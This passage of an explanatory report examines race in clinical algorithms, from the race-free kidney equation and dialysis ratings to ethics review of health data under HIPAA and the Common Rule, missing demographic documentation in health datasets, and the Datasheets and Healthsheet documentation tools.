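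A 2021 equation dropped race, and the national transplant network later had hospitals correct the waiting times of Black candidates whom the old equation had delayed. Mass General Brigham's *National Policy Associated with Increased Kidney Transplants for Black Patients* reports that more than 21,000 candidates gained an average of 1.7 years of waiting time. Black candidates received 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings after the change than before it. Other changes in the same years may have contributed, but the result is believable because moving people up a waiting list directly affects their access to a transplant. Axios' *Philadelphia hospitals drop race-based algorithms* (2024) reports that more than 720 patients in Philadelphia had moved up the lists by October 2024, and 63 of them had received a kidney that year.

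Lung medicine followed in 2023, when the American Thoracic Society recommended race-neutral equations for interpreting breathing tests, according to the American Geriatrics Society's *E-LeNS Email Archive*. The change in kidney care is still incomplete. In *From Equation to Equity*, McGovern (2026) describes uneven adoption of the 2021 equation among health systems. In June 2026, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organizations called for race-free estimates in medication decisions too.

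Old race adjustments can also remain in the data. KFF's *The Growing Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* warns that developers often train AI tools on clinical algorithms that have used race. If a developer uses ten years of eGFR results as an input, the earlier results for Black patients may be 16 percent too high, and the model will treat the switch to the new equation as a sudden loss of kidney function.

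### Arguments over race as an input

People who want race removed from formulas, not just the kidney formula, argue that including it can make differences caused by poverty or poor care look biological. They also object that it applies a group average to an individual, and that there is no good way to classify someone with one Black and one white parent. The cardiac arrest data illustrate the first problem. Black patients are more often treated in hospitals without round-the-clock cardiac facilities, and El Mir and colleagues warn that a model could attribute the resulting deaths to race. Doctors who trusted its prediction might then withdraw treatment from a Black patient too early.

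The main argument for keeping race in risk models is accuracy. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor and colleagues, 2023) describes the concern that leaving race out makes predictions worse for everyone, and worst for minority patients when their outlook differs from the average. Race corrections also don't always reduce care. According to KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making*, a heart disease calculator gave Black patients a higher risk than otherwise similar patients, which could lead to more of them getting statins. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*, a 2023 study of public comments on health algorithms, quotes a comment that defends even the kidney formula's use of race, on the grounds that equations without race consistently underestimated the directly measured kidney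 function of African American patients.

Better measurements can sometimes replace assumptions based on race. Cystatin C, a blood protein used to assess kidney function, depends less on muscle than creatinine does, so doctors who use it have less reason to guess a patient's muscle mass from race. Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), a physician's opinion piece, credits the debate over race with making this test more common. The Digital Medicine Society, which advises hospitals on abandoning harmful race-based formulas, likewise recommends replacing broad racial categories with more relevant, evidence-based factors.

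The case for including race is stronger where no better measurement is available, but it depends on the label, because adding race makes a model fit its label more closely. A closer fit probably brings the prediction nearer to the truth when the label is a cancer diagnosis, which in the cohort study came partly from state registries and death records. It can make the prediction less accurate when the label is cost. Mhasawade and colleagues found that adding race to a cost model widened the gap in illness. Zink and colleagues say that race adjustment may fail elsewhere because of biased labels, and they don't regard race adjustment as a substitute for better data.

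Deciding either way requires data on race, but in July 2025 Medicare stopped collecting race and ethnicity on several forms, including the one for patients starting treatment for kidney failure. Medicare rates dialysis centers by comparing the number of their patients who die with the number predicted by a formula, which had used race as an input. Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations* (2026) describes a simulation of the ratings without race and ethnicity, using 2017 to 2020 data from 6,895 centers. Of the centers with the highest proportions of Black patients, 27 percent moved into a better category although nothing about their care had changed. About 15 percent of the centers with fewer disadvantaged patients got worse ratings.

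The direction implies that the original formula predicted fewer deaths among Black dialysis patients than among others with similar records. If that prediction is sound, dropping race hides poor care at some centers, but if it reflects something missing from the records, the old ratings may have penalized those centers unfairly. The simulation doesn't show which ratings are more accurate, and that will be harder to find out without race data for new patients.

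## The ethical review that most health data never receive

People who work with health data make decisions such as treating a blank family history as a "no" or designing a risk score to predict cost. US law rarely requires anyone outside a project to examine these decisions. Rostamzadeh and colleagues say that too little ethical deliberation during data collection can worsen racial bias in health predictions. This is plausible, but there is very little evidence on whether more deliberation would reduce the bias.

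### What the American rules cover

HIPAA, the 1996 law behind the main federal rules on medical privacy, governs who may use and share identifiable health information. It applies to health plans, most providers and the companies that handle data for them. Parasidis, Pike and McGraw point out in *A Belmont Report for Health Data* (2019) that HIPAA doesn't require ethics review when an organization collects health data or reuses them later.

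Denise Carter's health system can therefore score her without asking her or an ethics committee. HIPAA lets it use her records for "health care operations", which include case management and care coordination, according to the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The full definition in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, also covers population-based work to improve health or reduce costs, which is almost exactly what a care management program does.

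The company that trains the model has even more freedom if it uses de-identified data. An organization can de-identify records by having a qualified statistician certify them, or by removing a list of identifiers such as names. HHS states that HIPAA then does not restrict their use or disclosure. Removing Denise's name protects her privacy, but the model can still learn from her record and millions of others that people who skip care cost little, and her health system then applies the model to her identified record.

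Research has stricter rules. The Common Rule, the main federal regulation on research with people, generally requires approval from an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that weighs a study's risks against its benefits. But the rule applies only to research that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates, and it defines research as work designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. A hospital ranking its own patients isn't trying to produce such knowledge. Studies of nonidentifiable information also fall outside the rule, as the Congressional Research Service's *Updated Common Rule* notes.

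Many studies of identifiable records are exempt too. The text in HHS's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) exempts secondary research without consent if it meets any one of these conditions:

- The records are publicly available.
- The researchers record the information in a form that doesn't readily identify anyone, and they don't contact or re-identify the subjects.
- HIPAA already regulates the use as health care operations, research or public health activity.
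- A federal agency, or someone working for it, uses information that the government collected for other purposes, under certain privacy laws.

The exemption for uses under HIPAA is very wide, and it leaves the matter to a law about privacy.

Even when a study reaches an IRB, the board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" as a research risk. The regulation gives effects on public policy as an example. A biased risk score harms patients when a hospital uses it, so this instruction excludes the harm that matters most here. One argument for the instruction is that without it, a board could block a study because its members disliked where the findings might lead.

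SACHRP, a committee that advises HHS, recommends in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* that IRBs also try to reduce risks to people who are not subjects of the study. It is unclear whether this would help patients whom a hospital ranks years later, because the instruction on long-range effects would still apply. Kathleen Akgün and Shelli Feder warn in the AMA Journal of Ethics' *Epidemiology and Clinical Practice* (2025) that labeling studies of de-identified records "not human subjects research" could weaken what oversight there is.

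### European data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data regardless of who holds them, while HIPAA doesn't apply to most health apps, retailers or life insurers. Under the GDPR, an organization that plans to process health data on a large scale must first assess the risks to people's rights. But the organization does this assessment itself, and the GDPR doesn't cover truly anonymous data. Parasidis and colleagues say the GDPR emphasizes notification, consent and deletion, and they cite research suggesting that most Europeans simply click "OK".

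The EU has required more of the researchers it funds. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes a research program in which every proposal considered for funding went through an ethics review. Applicants filled in a checklist, and outside experts then screened many of the proposals.

### A Belmont Report for health data

The Common Rule grew out of the Belmont Report of 1979, a response to abuses such as the Tuskegee study. The report named three principles for research on people: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Forty years later, Parasidis and colleagues, all lawyers, called for a similar report on health data.

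They argue that notice and consent are necessary but leave the ethical judgment to people who may have neither the time nor the expertise for it. They would add fairness to individuals and to society. Fairness to individuals means using data in ways people would reasonably expect. An employer could use data from a wellness program to improve the program, but not to decide promotions. Fairness to society rules out uses that cause or worsen inequities. Public health agencies could use data on patients' social conditions to plan their work, but insurers should not use those data to set premiums.

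A data ethics review board could put this into practice by examining projects that collect, analyze, share or sell health data. Its members could include developers, analysts, ethicists and representatives of the people in the data. Unlike an IRB, it would consider a project's effect on society. Because it would also review analysis, it could have asked the manufacturer of the tool in the 2019 study whether cost reflects need equally well for everyone.

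Most of what followed was more proposals, and HIPAA still doesn't require ethics review. The American Medical Association's *Research Handling of De-Identified Patient Data* (2024) makes recommendations on the collection, sale and use of such data. *Ethical Responsibilities for Companies That Process Personal Data* offers practical rules that companies can adopt voluntarily. Bioethics Today's *Translating Commercial Health Data Privacy Ethics into Change* casts doubt on whether voluntary rules will work, because consumers say they value privacy but often don't buy accordingly.

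### A question before privacy and fairness

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) is a viewpoint article by Clement Adebamowo of the University of Maryland and colleagues. It argues that reviews of privacy, consent, bias and fairness leave out an earlier step, checking whether a study's targets, proxies, labels, classification systems and population descriptions still accurately represent the people and conditions they stand for "at the point of use rather than the point of collection".

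The last phrase fits the 2019 case better than Rostamzadeh and colleagues' wording does, because the developer chose cost as the label only after clerks had filed the claims. A review only during data collection would have come too early to catch that choice.

Adebamowo and colleagues also say that a conventional test of validity would have cleared the cost label, because cost is a reliable measure of the use of care. This seems to underestimate the conventional test. A measure is valid if it captures what it is supposed to capture, and the tool was supposed to identify patients with complex health needs. The cost label would have failed a proper test of that. The article's new contribution is mostly the demand that someone run such a test before approving a project.

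The article offers ten prompts for journals, IRBs and committees that control access to data. Reviewers would consider, for example, whether a proxy could reflect access to care or cost instead of the intended condition, and whether a negative label might only mean that nobody tested the patient. They would use all ten prompts when a study makes claims about subgroups, equity, public health or clinical use, or about whether its results carry over to other populations. For other studies, they would use a single prompt, on whether the strongest claim goes beyond what the weakest part of the data can support. Depending on the answers, reviewers could narrow a claim, ask for more documentation or reject the project.

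Adebamowo and colleagues checked their framework only against published cases whose faults were already known. No one has tested whether reviewers using the prompts would notice an unknown fault. A commercial score might also never reach these reviewers.

### What reviewers would ask

A reviewer of the table that contains Denise's row could first ask who is missing from it. Claims data, for instance, leave out the uninsured. The reviewer could then ask why and how each column was recorded. The cost column exists because someone had to pay a bill, and the race column may contain a clerk's guess. Questionnaires such as Healthsheet can prompt a dataset's creators to answer similar questions without a committee.

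Another risk is group harm, which people suffer because they belong to a group, whether or not their own records are in the data. Denise could withhold her records and still get too low a score from a model that learned from patients like her. Neither individual consent nor removing names can prevent this.

Reviewers would also ask whom the developers consulted. Patients who ration their pills could have told a developer that a small pharmacy bill doesn't always mean good health. But Adebamowo and colleagues consider token consultation and diversity statements the least reliable signs that a community has any influence. They ask whether the community can contest a use of its data.

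### Indigenous control of data

Some Indigenous nations already have that power. First Nations in Canada follow the OCAP principles (ownership, control, access and possession), under which communities control how others collect and use their data. In the United States, the Navajo Nation has run its own research review board since the 1990s, and researchers need its approval to start a study and to publish the results.

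The federal Common Rule leaves in force tribal laws that give research subjects additional protection. American institutions working on a joint study must normally rely on a single IRB, unless tribal law requires further review.

These arrangements show that a community can routinely review research on itself, but not that the resulting data are more accurate or the predictions fairer. The arrangements also depend on a government that can speak for the group, which Black Americans as a group don't have. And a tribe can't easily protect people whom the records fail to identify, as happened with most of the American Indian and Alaska Native patients in Cowden and colleagues' Kansas City survey.

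### Whether review changes anything

There is little evidence that ethical review improves health data. Nobody seems to have compared risk scores built with such a review to scores built without one. The closest studies are about AI research in general.

The most encouraging results come from Stanford University, where researchers must complete an Ethics and Society Review to get money from a large AI funding program. They write a statement about their project's risks to society and how they will reduce them, and a panel from several disciplines responds. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the first year, when the panel reviewed 41 proposals, asked all 6 large projects and 10 of the 35 small ones to revise their plans, and eventually supported every one.

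One of the large projects planned AI tutors for schools. The panel asked who would be represented in the data and warned that a system rewarded for keeping students engaged might focus on those most likely to stay and neglect poorer students, who drop out more often. This resembles the problem with the cost label, because the system would optimize something easy to record instead of what its designers wanted. The panel noticed the problem before the project received any money. The researchers promised to test the system with diverse groups and to work with experts on educational equity, but this does not guarantee a better model.

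In a survey of the small projects, 58 percent of respondents said that the review had influenced their design. Among those whom the panel had asked to revise, 67 percent said so. Only 23 of the 35 projects responded. If the review influenced none of the other 12, the share falls to about 38 percent. Bernstein and colleagues, who were evaluating a program they had created, acknowledge that they had no baseline and that a few researchers had applied because of the review. The survey also recorded researchers' impressions and did not measure changes to their projects.

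In its first five years, the program reviewed over 160 proposals. Stanford HAI (2024), which runs the funding program, reports in a letter to the National Science Foundation that bias came up as a risk in 80 percent of projects and the exclusion of affected communities in 26 percent. The letter doesn't report how many datasets or models changed as a result.

*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) examines whether papers changed after reviewers raised ethical concerns. ICLR, a large AI conference, lets reviewers flag a paper for such concerns. The team found 2,498 flagged submissions and located later versions of 446 that had been rejected or withdrawn. Of these, 217 showed no visible response to the concern, and another 153 had mainly changed the wording. Only 76, or 17 percent, had changed their methods or procedures, for example by removing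 identifiers or adding a safety evaluation. Some authors made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped them after the paper was rejected.

Even the 17 percent may overstate the effect of the flags, because the study did not compare flagged papers with unflagged ones, and some authors might have made the changes anyway. But the study also could not count projects that researchers abandoned because of a flag.

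Timing may explain part of the gap between 58 and 17 percent. Stanford's panel reviews a plan, while conference reviewers usually see a study after researchers have collected the data. But the two figures also measure different things, and researchers may find it easier to say that a review influenced them than to change their methods.

More deliberation might not have prevented the bias that Obermeyer and colleagues found. A good panel might well have asked whether equally sick patients cost the same, but the question would have helped only if it led someone to analyze costs, diagnoses and race for the same patients.

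### The case against more review

More review takes time and money. Stanford HAI concedes that new requirements increase the time and expertise a funder needs, and suggests adding one or two reviewers to existing panels instead of creating new ones. Michael Bernstein, a founder of the Stanford program, expected complaints about red tape, but he said in an interview with the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences, *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, that every survey respondent was willing to go through the process again. The program already wanted to fund these respondents' projects. Delay can also harm patients. The 2019 study was a secondary use of medical records, so a slow board could have postponed the discovery of the bias.

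Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019), in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, say that ethics approval is already a "tick box" exercise for some researchers, and propose also reviewing studies afterward. Retrospective review would suit risk scores, because their errors are much easier to find once there are scores to examine. Parasidis and colleagues warn that a review board may end up protecting the institution that pays for it. As a safeguard, they suggest letting courts examine the board's findings and whether the organization followed reasonable recommendations.

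Reviewers may also lack the knowledge to spot a bad label. The Common Rule requires an IRB to have at least five members, including one with mainly scientific concerns and one with mainly nonscientific concerns. The board may invite outside experts, but they can't vote. Adebamowo and colleagues admit that many boards lack the expertise in epidemiology, genetics and measurement that their prompts require. Stanford gives each proposal to at least two panelists, one from the project's broad field and one with a complementary perspective. For health data, the panelist with the complementary perspective may be as important as the one from the field, because it was normal for the people who knew the most about risk scores to predict cost.

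## How missing dataset documentation blocks research on equity

A reviewer can question how someone defined a disease or filled in a race column only if the dataset's documentation explains it. Health datasets often lack this documentation, so researchers who want to compare racial groups must guess, write to the dataset's creators or look for other data. Rostamzadeh and colleagues asked people who work with health data about this problem, then tried to document three public datasets themselves.

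### Interviews with 21 experts

The team interviewed 21 people for between 30 minutes and three hours each. It first emailed specialists in fields such as medicine, machine learning, law and privacy, then contacted others they recommended. A majority considered three problems the most serious.

The most common complaint was that metadata, the information that explains what the data mean and where they came from, was often missing or scattered across several places. One interviewee said it took a lot of back and forth with the data provider to find out whether a "sex" column meant sex at birth or the gender a patient identifies with. A "race" column is similarly ambiguous because it may contain patients' own answers or clerks' guesses.

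Labels can be just as unclear. One interviewee asked whether a dataset defines a heart attack by a blood test or by symptoms, and said that such choices exclude women and ethnic minorities. Suppose that 100 Black and 100 white patients have heart attacks. Doctors order the blood test for 70 of the Black patients and 90 of the white patients, but record chest pain for 80 of each. A dataset that relies on the test will show fewer heart attacks among Black patients, while one that relies on chest pain will show equal numbers. A researcher who doesn't know which definition the dataset uses can't tell whether a racial gap in the data comes from heart disease or from testing.

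The third problem was unstated inclusion criteria, the rules that determine who gets into a dataset. Some hospitals treat only patients whom another doctor has referred, so their data leave out people whose doctors never refer them. An interviewee who knew one hospital could tell what kind of babies its newborn unit would X-ray, but said most people couldn't. The same problem affects medical scales. The most widely used disability score for multiple sclerosis was originally defined for men whom the US Army hospitalized during the Second World War. A user would want to know this before applying the score to women.

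The interviews show that experienced people run into these problems, but not how common the problems are. The sample was small and not random, and people who recommend one another may share views. The article doesn't report how many interviewees named each problem. The interviewees had received material about the project at least three days beforehand, which could have turned their attention to documentation. The team interviewed no one specifically as a patient, and it recommends involving patients in future work.

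Other researchers have found similar gaps. In *Perceptions of Data Set Experts on Important Characteristics of Health Data Sets*, a separate interview study, an expert asked to describe good data began with "extremely clear labels" and exactly how someone had decided on each one. *Assessing the documentation of publicly available medical image and signal datasets* (Galanty, Luitse and colleagues, 2024) checked the documentation of 37 public datasets of brain and body scans, eye photographs and heart recordings. Only 5 adequately described missing data, 7 stated the dataset's limitations, and 17 gave the dates of collection. About a quarter of the labeled datasets included the instructions the labelers had followed. The article reports that 26 of the 37 gave inclusion criteria, but its percentages for the three types of data imply about 18.

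### An attempt to document three datasets

Rostamzadeh and colleagues tested their questionnaire on three datasets they hadn't created. MIMIC-III contains the records of 46,520 intensive care patients at a Boston hospital from 2001 to 2012, and is the predecessor of the MIMIC-IV data on blood sugar testing. MSOAC contains clinical trial data on multiple sclerosis, and Floodlight contains the results of smartphone tests that people with the disease take.

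The team searched official websites, code repositories, research papers and news articles for the answers. How the creators had acquired each field was among the hardest things to find, even for MIMIC-III, which had some of the most detailed documentation. MIMIC-III was also the only one of the three datasets with summary statistics. The team could only assume from the website that the drug company Roche had paid for Floodlight.

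The completed questionnaire for MIMIC-III lists 70.89 percent of the patients as white, 9.4 percent as Black, 3.27 percent as Hispanic, 2.3 percent as Asian and 14.04 percent as "Other". The "Other" group is larger than the Black and Hispanic groups combined. The team could not easily find out who had assigned these categories or whether the patients knew. A researcher who finds a racial gap in MIMIC-III therefore can't judge how much incorrect entries have narrowed or widened that gap.

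The team also found no information about the devices that took the measurements. A researcher studying oxygen readings and skin tone would want to know which oximeters the hospital used. The team could not find out what the hospital had done for patients who spoke little English, either.

The team relied on public sources to fill in the questionnaire, and the hospital's staff might have been able to answer many of the questions left blank. The three datasets also can't represent health data in general, most of which are private. An analyst inside a hospital can ask the colleague who set up the race field, but an outsider may not know that the dataset exists.

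### Characteristics that nobody recorded

Documentation can't supply information that nobody collected. For example, developers use datasets of skin photographs to train models that detect skin cancer. To check whether a model misses more cancers on dark skin, an auditor needs photographs of cancers on dark skin and a record of which photographs those are.

Wen, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Characteristics of publicly available skin cancer image datasets*, found the patient's ethnicity for only 1,415 of nearly 107,000 freely available images (1.3 percent) and skin type for 2.1 percent. Dermatologists usually describe skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six categories based on how skin reacts to the sun.

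More recent reviews found little improvement. Alipour, Burke and Courtney (2024), in *Skin Type Diversity in Skin Lesion Datasets*, found that 3 of 54 public datasets recorded skin type. One of the three had a single image of the darkest type, so a model tested on it could only score 0 or 100 percent accuracy for that type. Sollis, Bunnell and colleagues (2026), in *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?*, found that 3 of 35 datasets recorded it. The archive that appeared most often in the reviews they examined has no systematic labels for skin type.

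People can sometimes add missing skin types later by looking at the photographs. In Fitzpatrick 17k, a dataset of 16,577 images, annotators assigned a skin type to all but 565. Only 635 of the images showed the darkest type. Labeling images this way is new data collection, and it can't produce photographs of patients who never saw a dermatologist.

Race was also missing from many reports of COVID-19 cases. In the AMA Journal of Ethics, Abigail Echo-Hawk and colleagues describe an early study of infections among American Indian and Alaska Native people that could include only 23 states, because the others had reported race and ethnicity for less than 70 percent of cases. A note explaining the gaps would have warned readers not to treat the results as national, but researchers would still have needed the missing data to know how many American Indian and Alaska Native people were infected in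 the other states.

If a dataset has no race column, an outside researcher often can't tell whether the hospital removed patients' answers before releasing the data or never asked about race. With good documentation, the researcher would know whether to request access to the removed answers or start collecting data on race.

### Information that creators have but don't report

Documentation helps most when a dataset's creators already have the information. *A global review of publicly available datasets for ophthalmological imaging* (Khan, Liu and colleagues, 2020) examined 94 downloadable datasets of eye images. For 74 percent, the creators reported nothing about patients' age, sex or ethnicity, not even as totals for the whole dataset. Only 15 percent came with inclusion criteria. Most of the images came from research studies or routine care, where staff normally record at least a patient's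 age and sex, so many of the creators could probably have reported more.

Some of these datasets may have better descriptions now, but reporting is also poor for products on the market. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covers 192 datasets that researchers used to test AI products for eye images that are commercially available in Europe, Australia and the United States. Data on ethnicity were available for 21 percent of the datasets, and data on age for 52 percent.

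The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes summaries of the evidence for the AI devices it authorizes. *Artificial intelligence in cardiology* cites a study of 692 devices from 1995 to 2023, in which 3.6 percent of the summaries reported patients' race or ethnicity. For 2024, *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports 15.5 percent (26 of 168 devices). Reporting has probably improved, though part of the increase could come from differences in how the two teams counted. Manufacturers may have had data on race that the summaries left out, but a hospital that reads a summary without it can't tell whether anyone tested the device on Black patients.

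Researchers may also know the makeup of their data and still not report results for each group. Sollis and colleagues cite a review that found 22 studies of skin cancer AI in which at least a tenth of the training data came from people of color. None of the 22 reported accuracy by skin type. If the test data also recorded skin type, the researchers could have calculated accuracy for each type without recruiting more patients.

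Journals don't seem to have corrected this on their own. *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies* looked at papers published in highly cited eye journals from 2020 to 2023. About 36 percent reported the race, ethnicity or ancestry of the people studied, and that share did not rise steadily. More than 80 percent did not discuss limitations in that reporting.

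A dataset's creators can describe it much better when they make it than decades later, when the people who knew what a column meant may have retired. One expert whom Rostamzadeh and colleagues interviewed worked with health data up to 30 years old and said that finding documentation for them was extremely challenging.

### Patients merged into "other"

Analysts often combine small racial groups into one category called "other", which can hide large differences between them. Suppose that 10 percent of white patients at a hospital have a bad outcome, as do 8 percent of the 900 Asian patients and 20 percent of the 100 Native American patients. If the Asian and Native American patients are combined as "other", that category has 72 + 20 = 92 bad outcomes among 1,000 patients, or 9.2 percent. The "other" patients appear to do slightly better than white patients, although Native American patients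 have bad outcomes at twice the rate of white patients.

*Population-Based Estimates for the Prevalence of Multiple Sclerosis in the United States* shows how an "other" category for race comes about. The study combined data from Medicare, Medicaid, the veterans' health system and commercial insurers. Each source had its own codes for race and ethnicity, which the researchers couldn't change, so they kept only the categories that all the sources shared. They put Asian, Pacific Islander, Native American and multiracial patients into "other", along with everyone whose race was unknown. Patients of unknown race alone made up 7 percent of the Medicaid data. The article documents this clearly, but a reader still can't use the combined data to estimate how common the disease is among Native Americans.

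Even newer, thoroughly documented datasets can combine several ethnic groups into one category. *A Datasheet for the INSIGHT Moorfields Cornea Anterior Segment Dataset (CADMUS)* describes eye images from 22,482 patients in London. "Other Ethnic Groups" make up 24.9 percent of the patients, a larger share than either Asian or Black patients. To divide that group, researchers would have to find more detailed answers in the hospital's records or ask the patients again.

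Echo-Hawk and colleagues call the removal of Indigenous people from data "data genocide", a term that the Urban Indian Health Institute in Seattle uses. They point out that American Indian and Alaska Native women have some of the highest rates of pregnancy-related death, but that most analyses group them under "other". Analysts usually justify this by the group's small size. Echo-Hawk and colleagues reply that the analysts' own practices make the group smaller, because hospitals record many of its members as another race, and studies often count only people who report no other race.

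Counting only single-race patients would have left no American Indian or Alaska Native patients in Cowden and colleagues' Kansas City survey, because all of them also had another identity. The Urban Indian Health Institute recommends counting everyone who reports being American Indian or Alaska Native, alone or with another identity. Analysts can do this without collecting new data if the database has kept all of each patient's answers.

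Separating racial groups can greatly change the results. *Racial Disparities in Cancer Stage at Diagnosis and Survival*, a study of teenagers and young adults in the United States, reported American Indian and Alaska Native patients separately. They had the lowest ten-year survival of any group for cancers of the brain and nervous system, lung, ovary and testis. The numbers were small and the estimates uncertain, but merging the groups would have hidden this possible disparity.

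When a patient's race is recorded incorrectly, researchers need a second source to correct it. *Assessment of Racial Misclassification Among American Indian and Alaska Native Identity* reviewed studies of cancer data and found that 45 (82 percent) had dealt with such errors by linking patients to Indian Health Service or tribal clinic records. In *Racial Misclassification of American Indian and Alaska Native People*, Rusk, Chamberlain and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic (2025) describe these errors as an unexpected hurdle in a study of medical records, and also recommend combining several sources. Researchers can learn from a dataset's description that they need other records, but they still have to get permission to use them.

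### Secret data and models

A hospital or company may record everything an auditor needs but not share it. The 2019 team could explain the bias it found only because it had unusual access to a commercial tool's inputs, scores and label. Most researchers have to work with what the hospital or company publishes.

Very little information is often available about how AI medical devices were tested. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices cleared from 1995 to 2023. Sample sizes were available for 46.7 percent, and the locations of study sites for 18.4 percent. Without a sample size, a reader can't tell whether a claim about Black patients is based on 5 people or 500. According to *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty*, only 1.9 percent of the files on FDA-listed AI devices included a link to a scientific publication.

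Even data that researchers call public can be hard to access. Khan and colleagues identified 140 datasets of eye images, but 27 that were supposed to be open had broken links, owners who didn't reply or similar problems. Another 19 required a license, an ethics committee's approval or payment, which in one case was £2,250 plus tax.

Companies have commercial reasons for secrecy, since data are expensive to assemble and competitors could copy a model. Owners may also prefer not to draw attention to flaws. One person interviewed by Rostamzadeh and colleagues imagined the creator of a "very weird" dataset wanting to hide that it was weird.

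A description can solve part of this problem without revealing much to competitors. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of international recommendations, acknowledges the commercial concern but argues that summaries are valuable even if the owner doesn't share the data. For example, a statement that the tool in the 2019 study predicted next year's total medical cost would have let a hospital ask whether equally sick patients cost the same. But answering that question would still have required costs, diagnoses and race for the same patients, and checking the tool itself would have required its scores.

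### Privacy as a reason to withhold detail

The best argument for withholding detail is that detail can expose patients. In the same issue of the AMA Journal of Ethics, Akgün and Feder say that individual privacy may conflict with the need for good data on whole populations. They warn that patients might be easier to identify from scans, clinical notes, genetic data or records of rare diseases. Members of small groups are also at greater risk. If a table for a rural clinic lists one Native American man in his forties with HIV, his neighbors may be able to work out who he is.

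Publishers of health data can protect the privacy of patients from small racial groups by leaving those groups' cells blank or merging the groups into "other". Both methods remove information about the groups that are already hardest to study. According to Akgün and Feder, letting patients opt out has a similar drawback, because those who leave may differ from those who stay.

Much of the information researchers lack is about how the data was collected and labeled, so privacy is a poor reason for leaving it out. A dataset's creator can explain that clerks filled in the race column, that "heart attack" means a positive blood test, or that the hospital accepts only referred patients, without revealing anything about any patient.

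Dataset creators can set different access rules for different parts of the patients' data. *A multimodal paired slit-lamp photography and anterior segment optical coherence tomography dataset* describes data from 286 people, including photographs and scans of their eyes. Anyone can download the tables, the documentation and a dictionary that explains the columns, but access to the images is controlled because they might still identify someone. For MIMIC-III, researchers must complete a training course and sign an agreement before they can see patient records.

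Even when access to a dataset is controlled, protecting patients' privacy can limit research on equity. The public version of MIMIC-III omits addresses and shifts all dates, so researchers can't use it to compare care between neighborhoods. Approved researchers could study these details inside a hospital's own secure system, but only if the hospital cooperates.

Echo-Hawk and colleagues want more detailed data on Indigenous people, but they also say each tribe has a right to govern how others collect and use data about its members. Under that principle, a researcher who wants to divide the "other" racial category into specific groups may need a tribe's agreement as well as a hospital's.

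## Tools for documenting health datasets, and whether they work

Since 2018, several groups have written questionnaires and guidelines to get dataset creators to record what outsiders can't find out. These tools could make a poorly chosen label much easier to notice. But very few health datasets come with a completed questionnaire, and nobody seems to have shown that the questionnaires make predictions fairer.

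### From datasheets to the Healthsheet

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that each machine learning dataset come with a datasheet, like the ones manufacturers supply for electronic components. The field had no standard way of documenting datasets at the time. The 2021 version has 56 questions in seven sections, which run from the reasons for creating the dataset to the plans for maintaining it.

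Writing a datasheet can also reveal unnoticed problems. Rostamzadeh and colleagues give the example of BookCorpus, a collection of books that companies had used to train language models. Two researchers who wrote a datasheet for it found several thousand duplicated books. In a health dataset, duplicated records could make a model's results inaccurate and affect patients' safety.

The Healthsheet has 83 questions in 11 sections. In *Dataset documentation for responsible AI*, Heinke, Huang and colleagues (2026) broke the Healthsheet and the questionnaire it was adapted from into individual pieces of information. They found that the Healthsheet contains nearly all of the original's content, and that about 31 percent of the Healthsheet is new.

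Some of the new questions concern versions, because health datasets change as hospitals add patients and correct errors. The Boston hospital behind the MIMIC datasets changed its record system in 2008, so a sudden shift in a measurement that year might come from the software rather than the patients. In a Healthsheet, creators state which version they are describing, what changed and why. They also list any widely used "sub-versions", which other researchers make by adding their own labels or tasks.

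The questions on accessibility cover the languages staff used with patients, the provisions for people with disabilities, and the inclusion criteria. A smartphone test for multiple sclerosis, for example, may be hard for someone with a tremor or poor eyesight to use, so the dataset could lack many of the patients with the worst symptoms.

A dataset's creators explain why they recorded race and other demographic categories and who assigned them, such as the patient, an investigator or an existing database. They also state whether patients knew about this and whether there is a way to correct an entry. An auditor could then learn whether the race in Denise Carter's record was her own answer or a clerk's guess, if the creators knew.

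Other questions cover devices and confounding factors. If a hospital scans most of its sick patients on one machine and most of its healthy patients on another, a model may learn to recognize the machine instead of the disease. If one site treated most of the Black patients and another most of the white patients, a difference between the sites could look like a difference between the groups.

The most detailed section is about labels. Dataset creators explain who assigned the labels, what guidelines the labelers followed, how often they disagreed and whether they were paid. The creators also state whether the label is a "gold standard", such as a cancer confirmed by biopsy, or a proxy computed from other data.

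The experts whom Rostamzadeh and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether documentation should include the demographics of the team that created a dataset. The argument for including them was that a team's background may influence which diseases get studied. Sickle cell disease, which mainly affects Black people, gets much less research funding than cystic fibrosis, which mainly affects white people, although the two are similarly severe. One expert objected that the team's demographics might explain why a dataset exists but would do little to help people interpret it. Rostamzadeh and colleagues propose asking about both demographics and expertise, but the questionnaire in their appendix covers only expertise.

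### Two completed Healthsheets

AI-READI is a diabetes dataset that combines several types of data and belongs to a National Institutes of Health program. Its team, which includes some of Heinke's co-authors, chose the Healthsheet because of its focus on health. More than 15 people took over two months to complete it. The number of people suggests that no single member of the team knew how the others had collected and processed everything.

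The other example is the Healthsheet that Rostamzadeh and colleagues completed for MIMIC-III from public sources. One of its useful details is that the dates of death come from the Social Security death registry, so a developer who uses death as a label doesn't have to rely on the hospital's own records.

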